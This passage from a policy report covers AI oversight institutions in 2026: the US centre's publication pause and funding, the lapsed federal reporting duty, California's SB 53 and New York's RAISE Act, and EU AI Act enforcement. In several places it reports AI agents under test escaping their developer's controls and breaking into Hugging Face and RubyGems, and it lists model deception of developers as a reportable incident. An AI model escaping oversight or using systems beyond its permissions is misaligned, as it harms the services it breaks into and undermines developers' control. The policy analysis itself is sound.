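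The pause probably applied mainly to reviews of American companies' models. A public report on one of those could reveal weaknesses before the developer has fixed them, or annoy a company whose cooperation is voluntary. A report on a freely available Chinese model carries less of that risk and lets the administration show that American models are ahead. The White House may also have relaxed the pause. Budd's letter of 26 June had praised the centre's public work on Chinese models, and the GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks later. The exact terms of the pause remain uncertain because the reports of it rely on unnamed officials.

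The pause may have changed less than it first appeared, because the centre was already keeping most of what it learned about American models private. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but those that stand out in its news from the previous year are of DeepSeek's models. Even so, the order to stop showed that White House officials could decide what the centre told the public, which mattered more for its future than the loss of a few reports.

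One of the later publications dealt with loss of control, which the centre's mission text does not mention. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. The practices start with technical controls and monitoring, then cover shutting the agent down, checking containment before restarting it and notifying the government. The summer's break-ins had made loss of control a demonstrable risk, and the centre still had staff who could write about it.

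### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress provided up to $10 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The higher figure of about $15 million adds half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology. The loan dates from before the first renaming and covered a narrower set of tasks, but IFP thinks they overlap enough to count it.

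The comparisons with Britain also fit these figures. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million for 2025/26 is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's "almost six times". Its £60 million for 2026/27 is $80 million, or eight times $10 million, which matches ABC News's "one-eighth".

| Funding figure | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Money from Congress, fiscal year 2026 | up to 10 million |
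| The same, with half of the loan | about 15 million |
| Limit in the House bill, 2027 to 2032 | 20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | 26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | 27 million |
| IFP's estimate for every assigned task | 84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to the House bill | 100 million |

IFP thinks $26 million would let the centre run basic tests, set initial standards and give policymakers a clearer view of the main risks. It estimates that carrying out everything in the Action Plan would take $84 million. IFP wants the centre to grow, but it based both estimates on interviews with testing organisations and staffing at comparable institutes, and even the higher one is close to what Britain spends.

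Officials prepared the president's request for $27 million before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, so it can't have been a response to the alarm those models caused. The administration wanted to nearly double the centre's funding while AI risk was still a minor political issue. It therefore seems unlikely that it planned to deprive the centre of money, although a request doesn't commit the White House to any spending until Congress approves it.

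### A law for the centre

The House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre in law. The vote showed bipartisan support and came two weeks after the White House had restricted the centre's publications.

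The committee found funding harder to agree on. The bill authorises spending of $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year, as it once did for OTA. Transformer explains that House rules barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure and promised to work on it before a full House vote.

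The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would protect the centre by setting out its duties in law, including tests of American and foreign frontier models under voluntary agreements. The director would have a guaranteed place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Fall had no such right when officials were arguing about Anthropic's models. The director would also define which models count as frontier systems for the centre's purposes. The June order gave a similar decision to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, so the bill could lead to two competing federal definitions.

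The bill lets the director decide whether to publish an assessment, which would have given Fall a legal basis for resisting the June pause. But the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoints the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. An administration could still remove a director after four days. The centre would also need a company's consent to publish information from that company.

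Other clauses are meant to keep the centre weak. It would have no power to make or enforce rules, and no government could regulate a company's related activities using information the company had given the centre. Only 15 of its experts could receive salaries above the normal federal limits. The section would expire after five years, so the centre's supporters would soon have to win another vote. These limits look like concessions made to win broad support. They make the centre acceptable to companies and to members of Congress who dislike regulation, much as Moe would have predicted.

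Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST into another part of the Commerce Department, and have it license private organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The bill would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed this, and according to Transformer it left the bill with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

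Neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026. The smaller bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but in late November the office was still using the name it took after Trump's September order. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Stronger friends or stronger rivals

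Renewed attention to AI risk brought the centre some benefits. A House committee voted to give it a statutory basis, OpenAI lobbied for it, and a Republican senator defended its right to publish. The October guidance carried its name alongside those of the NSA and CISA, and Reuters described it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. The rest of the government suddenly needed the expertise of staff who had spent two years working on agent behaviour and cyberattacks.

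Yet almost everything the centre gained was a promise or a share in someone else's project. By November it had no permanent director, no statute and no sign of extra money, and it could no longer decide what to publish. Other offices ran the new classified tests and decided whether Anthropic could sell its models. The centre had been in a better position in early 2026, when it attracted less interest.

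The centre kept its supporters, but once frontier models looked like an urgent threat to banks and national security, people with far more power wanted control of the subject. A small office inside a measurement agency could not resist them. In this report's terms, the centre was partly hollowed out, because it lost authority but kept its staff's expertise and its access to models. Downs and the later research on policy feedback describe a different danger, in which supporters drift away and an institution declines from neglect.

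The June order might have sidelined the centre even if it had been well led. But its leadership was disrupted or missing from April to November, which made it easier to ignore. The White House caused much of that disruption. The centre may also have had more influence than outsiders could see, since secrecy would hide its successes as well as its failures. Bessent or Wiles, for example, may have relied on its test results without mentioning them. Transformer nevertheless concluded that the results had little effect on what the administration did.

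Some people think moving the centre closer to the White House could solve this problem. They argue that it would bring more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. The British institute offers some support for this view, since its technology chief advises the prime minister and its budget is several times the American centre's. An official who works near Kratsios and Cairncross might hear about an export control before it happens, which is better than sending a technical briefing to people after they have taken sides.

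The British institute, however, kept its own leadership and continued to publish while it gained influence. The American arrangement would move senior people out of a very small office and put them under Cairncross, one of the officials who had restricted its publications. It would also tie them to a White House whose AI staff changes quickly, so an informal reporting line may end when the next official leaves. Sacks had left his post by June, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was planning to leave by the end of that month.

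More funding would be the clearest sign that the centre's closeness to the White House was helping. IFP thinks the president's budget request for fiscal 2028 is the administration's strongest means of influencing how much Congress later gives the centre. A request near $84 million would support the optimists' view. Another request of around $27 million would leave the centre with a prominent place in the White House but too few staff to do its assigned work.

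## US reporting duties, from a federal order to state laws

The US centre could test a model only if the developer agreed. For about a year, however, another office in the Commerce Department could require AI companies to provide information. President Biden created this reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and President Trump ended it on his first day back in office. California and New York have since passed laws that bring back much of it.

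### A duty borrowed from defence law

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Secretary to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The companies had to report on:

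- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication

Anyone who owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

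Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second and its machines shared a fast enough network in one data centre. At that speed, a training run would reach the model threshold in

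10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so training a reportable model would take longer than that maximum implies. Still, officials would have learned from the cluster reports who was able to train such a model before anyone started.

Congress had not passed a law requiring any of this, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, describes it as a Cold War law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act allows the government to demand information for studies of whether American industry can meet military needs, so the Commerce Department had to present its AI safety questions as part of such a study. It argued that manufacturers were building AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure.

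The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports. Each quarter, companies would list any large training runs or cluster purchases planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models, tripled the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster, and left biological models to a separate survey.

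The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that few if any models then in use had needed that much computation. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or just over eight weeks of one person's time.

### Why the duty had few defenders

The rule was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The department never issued a final rule.

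Federal officials had benefited most from the reports, because they learned what companies were building before the public did. But the bureau had to keep companies' answers confidential, so researchers, journalists and state governments could not depend on them. Companies could benefit from a government test, but they got little in return for the staff time they spent on quarterly reports.

The proposal also drew criticism from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which objected to the use of computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). No organised group seems to have fought to save the duty. It had existed too briefly and too secretly for anyone outside the government to rely on it.

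Trump's order of June 2026 revived some similar tasks, but only on a voluntary basis.

### What California and New York require

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used their recommendations to expand another bill, SB 53. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the approach as "trust, but verify", in which companies design their own safety measures but must disclose them so that others can check.

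Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action had sponsored it. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in mid-2025 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

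New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this version closely follows California's law in many respects.

Both states' laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the federal duty with the rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

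| | Federal duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Statute | Statute |
| Published documents | None | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Safety framework, and a report on each new model |
| Confidential reports | Training, weights, test results and clusters | Risks from the company's internal use of its models | Risks from the company's internal use of its models |
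| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Who receives the reports | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | January 2024 to January 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

A safety framework explains how a company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects its weights and responds to incidents. Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

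The two states define a reportable incident in the same way. It has to be one of the following:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or gains unauthorised access to them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

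A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in certain ways, such as by helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escaping its developer's control. If an incident poses an immediate danger to life, both laws require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

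In both states only the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, except that New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, so the penalties may matter less than the bad publicity. California's law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

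### What the states took from earlier rules

The state laws' clearest inheritance from Biden's order is the threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators could have chosen many other figures or a different measure, so they probably took this one from the order. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control appear in both the order's definition of a dual-use model and the states' definition of catastrophic risk. Like the federal proposal, the state laws call for confidential quarterly reports, although they let a company propose a different schedule.

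The companies developed the safety frameworks themselves, and many had promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish one. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but reported too inconsistently to protect the public. The RAISE Act repeats this finding almost word for word. Companies can also meet the duty to report on new models with the system cards (technical notes) they already publish at release.

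The state laws leave out much of the information the federal government had sought. They do not require reports on who owns large computing clusters or which training runs a company plans to start in the next six months, and they set no lower threshold for biological models. But they add incident reports and make much more of the information public.

### SB 53's first year

In July 2026, about seven months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. No injuries were reported, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The agents had escaped OpenAI's controls, but the law counts an escape only if the agents deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe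 materially more likely. Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the original bill.

Nobody outside California's government can easily tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The law exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027. New York does not require companies to report incidents until that same month.

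On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

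News reports of the lawsuit do not mention any claim under SB 53, and no penalty under it appears to have been made public by December 2026. Bonta may have used the older laws because they let him ask a judge to change how OpenAI operates and to take away profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for limited fines against developers. The new law's first major test showed that it required too little information about the kind of accident that had happened.

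California responded by trying to strengthen the law. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). On 18 September, Newsom issued an order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

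The Governor of California published the resulting proposals in November, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order a model's emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Reich, formerly of the federal institute, was one of the four experts who advised on the proposals. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

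### Attempts to override the states

Companies would generally prefer one national rule to many state rules, and the Trump administration has argued for one. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI regulation as part of the president's large spending bill, Government Technology reported. The experts advising Newsom argued at the time that states could adapt policy to their residents' needs and still leave room for federal action. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, so opposition extended well beyond Democrats.

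Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the White House's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the Federal Communications Commission would also consider a national reporting standard that "preempts conflicting State laws". The administration had scrapped an earlier federal reporting duty, but it was now considering a new one because a federal standard could displace the states' rules.

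An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, find a federal agency with the authority to override it, or ask Congress to act. In March 2026 it sent Congress recommendations for a single national approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul signed the final RAISE Act the same month, so the December order had not led New York to drop its law.

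Most Democrats opposed the draft Great American AI Act's override of state laws, and the draft has almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. None of these efforts appears to have blocked either state's reporting duties by December 2026.

The federal government may also find the state laws more acceptable because they allow for a federal replacement. Each lets state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict, though New York would still want copies of the reports. A future federal law could also cancel the state duties, and SB 53 provides that it would yield to such a law.

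### Whether the federal duty persisted

The federal duty ended, and the Commerce Department stopped collecting the reports. No staff or records moved to California. For more than 11 months, from Trump's revocation to the start of SB 53, no comparable duty existed in the United States. Kaufman expected a closed agency's work to move to another part of the government, but here state legislators had to create a new system.

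The threshold, the list of dangers and the practice of publishing safety frameworks lasted because they were public and specific enough for legislators elsewhere to put into a bill. Copying them took legislators who already wanted an AI law, but no political support for Biden's order itself. This kind of survival is weak because it depends on someone elsewhere taking an interest. The copies also left out the early warning about training runs, which the federal government might have found most useful in 2026.

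The sixth prediction, that binding duties are hard to remove once they are law, fits the state laws better than the federal order. The federal duty was binding, but the president ended it alone by revoking the order. Opponents of the state laws have had to seek votes in Congress or a favourable court ruling, and so far they have won neither. They had more success before the laws took effect. California dropped its audit requirement. New York repealed the first version of the RAISE Act soon after passing it and replaced it with one closer to California's, which kept the main reporting duties but postponed the start by about nine months.

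### Who might defend the state laws

New York's law creates an office dedicated to carrying it out, and this office is the most secure defender of the reporting duties. Large developers have to pay its costs, so it is less exposed to the kind of budget cut that closed OTA. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide, highlights the office's power to write further rules without a new law. But the companies paying for the office may well press for a smaller one with fewer demands. In California, the Office of Emergency Services handles the reports alongside many other duties, and would carry on without them.

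Auditors could become a stronger group of supporters. SB 53 gave them little business because it only requires companies to describe their use of outside evaluators. But in 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The register comes with minimum standards for audits required by state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If California later makes outside testing mandatory, auditors will stand to lose customers from a repeal.

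A 2026 analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee found that support for independent evaluation was growing in industry, in other states and among federal policymakers. That support came before the law guaranteed most auditors any work, so it probably comes more from worry about AI than from policy feedback.

The companies' position is less clear. A developer that has already written its framework and trained staff to file reports gains little from a repeal, and may want its competitors to face the same costs. Because New York copied California's definitions, a company can reuse much of its work in both states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) found the two laws' scopes essentially identical, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois has since adopted a similar framework. Shared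 rules make the lock-in Pierson described more likely. They would also make it easier to write a single federal law, which companies might prefer to matching state laws.

OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 is the best evidence so far of a company supporting the law after it passed. But OpenAI made the request a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it badly needed to look responsible. Stronger evidence would be a company defending the law against a weaker federal alternative when it was under no such pressure.

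Several people who helped write *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. They give the state and the companies staff who understand how the law works, though they are too few to count as a lobby. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early choices, such as how much detail a framework needs, to shape its management of AI risk for years. A new governor will make some of those choices, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

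## The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models

The European Union's duties on AI developers have a firmer legal basis than anything in Britain or the United States. They are in the AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in every member state. Any amendment must be proposed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and agreed by both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. California's and New York's laws are also statutes, but Congress could override them. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to make it easier on business, but barely changed the duties on general-purpose models.

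### How the models came into the Act

The Act began as a law about particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. France proposed extending it to general-purpose models around the spring of 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, so the idea predates the alarm of 2023. By late 2023, according to Kraus, France had changed sides and joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and arguing that companies should regulate themselves.

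Kraus links the change to Mistral, a French AI start-up that had raised €105 million that June. Cédric O, a co-founder and former French secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The final Act kept binding duties despite the three governments' opposition.

The duties fall on providers, the companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a thousandth of the threshold in Biden's order and the American state laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out what every provider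 must do:

- document certain information about the model for the authorities and for companies that build products on it
- adopt a policy on copyright
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training

The most advanced models may also pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm. The 2024 text presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's examples of systemic risks include biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control.

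All these duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until 2027 to comply.

### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign it get a recognised way to show that they are obeying the Act. Those that sign the safety and security chapter promise, for example, to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

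Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code of practice (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules stifle innovation (CADE Project, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*). The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

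Mistral signed less than two years after its co-founder's warning, accepting a detailed version of the rules he had opposed. By then it had little to gain from staying out, because the duties were already law and most of its large competitors were signing.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

As leaders' attention moved to competitiveness in 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the Act's rollout, and the Trump administration lobbied against putting the Act into effect. The rules for high-risk AI, meaning AI used where mistakes could seriously harm people's safety or rights, were due to start in August 2026. According to Cooley, businesses and member states complained that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

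On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started automatically.

| Part of the Act | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | From August 2025 | No change |
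| Commission's power to enforce those duties | From August 2026 | No change |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |

The Omnibus amended only one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act (a formal decision on how to apply a law), but it must still publish its view of whether a code is adequate. The change makes little practical difference, because companies can rely on a code the Commission has judged adequate.

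The Omnibus gave more authority to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model duties. The office already supervised AI systems whose provider had also built the underlying model. The Omnibus extended this supervision to systems whose underlying model comes from another company in the same corporate group, and to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect business premises, order access and impose daily penalties for all these systems. The Omnibus also banned AI systems designed to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

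The case that the Omnibus weakened the Act therefore rests mainly on the high-risk rules. Delaying those rules also lets more systems avoid them, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the rules, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, though. Legislators may also find it easier to postpone the rules a second time.

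The Act's duties on catastrophic risks from frontier models kept both their content and their dates under the Omnibus. For those risks, defenders of the Omnibus can say, largely correctly, that the core of the Act stayed in force. Their argument is weaker for other harms, such as a biased system turning down a job applicant in 2028.

### Why the model duties escaped

Changing the EU rules required a new law, which slowed the changes. Trump ended the American reporting duty in a day, while the Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to law. But legislators delayed the high-risk rules, which were in the same Act, so the legal basis alone cannot explain why the model duties fared better.

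Timing probably mattered more. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the model duties had applied for three and a half months, and the main companies had signed the code and begun to comply. A delay would have helped them less than it helped companies still waiting for standards on high-risk AI. The code had also been ready before the model duties began, which removed the best practical argument for postponing them.

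The two sets of rules also had different opponents. The high-risk rules affect many industries, so a wide range of European businesses had reason to complain, much as American businesses did about regulation in the 1970s. Machinery makers won a change so that most of the Act no longer applies to AI in their products, and the EU will write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The model duties fall on far fewer companies, and the largest of these are American. European governments had less reason to help them than to help their own manufacturers.

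Parliament and the Council approved the final text in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the alarm over AI agents that summer came too late to be the reason the model duties survived. The Commission had proposed a larger role for the AI Office in November 2025, as Mondaq reports, when leaders were paying little attention to AI risk. Worry about Anthropic's Mythos may have influenced the last months of negotiation, but it can't explain the original proposal.

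### A small office with large powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give the Office access to their models. This access can include the source code. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

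The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the maximum fine in WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If a company's worldwide annual turnover is *T*, the limit is

the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × *T*

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53.

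The office has few people to use these powers. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different figure for the unit that evaluates models. By comparison, the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties.

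The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would increase the office's staff by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Omnibus requires the office to have "adequate resources" but doesn't guarantee a specific sum, and the normal budget procedure still applies. The Act therefore protects the duties better than it protects the staff who enforce them. As with OTA, legislators could leave the law unchanged and still provide too little money to carry it out.

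Outside experts make up for some of this. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists advises the office and national authorities, though it first met only shortly before enforcement began. The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Until then, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative. More than 30 providers received requests, and those whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The Commission asked how they protected their models from attackers, whether they allowed independent testing and how they monitored models after release.

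*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". An incident in May had already shown the limits of those rules. OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software, and the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the incident report the Act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The duty to report applied at the time, but the power to fine companies did not begin until August, which may make the failure to report harder to punish.

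In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to the summer's break-ins and says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed were much the same as those in the August requests, so it is unclear how much of this was new.

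Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act is product law, built around when a company places something on the market, and some of the models involved were still in testing. The Commission maintains that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on the office's powers over unreleased models. Another researcher, Harshvardhan Pandit, pointed out that even a recall might achieve little, because a provider could say it had shut down the model and moved to a different one.

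If a court rejects the Commission's reading, the Act will have the same gap as SB 53, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack. That would be a case of drift, since companies now run powerful agents for long periods before releasing them, and the law's wording has not changed to match.

The Commission appears not to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model, or recalled a model, by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation whose findings must hold up on appeal, but politics may also slow the Commission down. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". That fine shows that the prospect of American anger does not always stop the Commission.

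### Who has defended the duties

Members of the European Parliament have been among the Act's most visible defenders. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He later called on the Commission to give the AI Office political backing, money and experts. Because he helped write the Act, Benifei has a personal stake in its success, as a law's early defenders often do.

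Before August, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission's leaders, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups pressed EU leaders again in November to support full enforcement. These groups can defend the Act in public, but most have no commercial interest in it.

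Some businesses do. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after the break-in. Its members are the kind of firms that build products on other companies' models. The Act entitles such firms to information about those models, and they can report providers to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. Authors and publishers have a similar interest, because the training summaries may help them find out whether a developer used their work. The Commission has already pursued providers that failed to publish a summary.

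The model developers have been quieter. Signing the code shows that they prepared to comply, but not that they would oppose a repeal. The lawyers and consultants who help them comply have a clearer financial interest in keeping the duties. Mätzler's firm, for example, acts as the EU representative of model providers.

This constituency is broader than any the American reporting duty had, and it formed partly because the Act gave specific groups something to use. However, most of its visible campaigning came after the Omnibus negotiations ended, so it probably doesn't explain why the model duties survived them. It may matter more for the office's budget. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was already facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

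## The AI summits and the company commitments made at them

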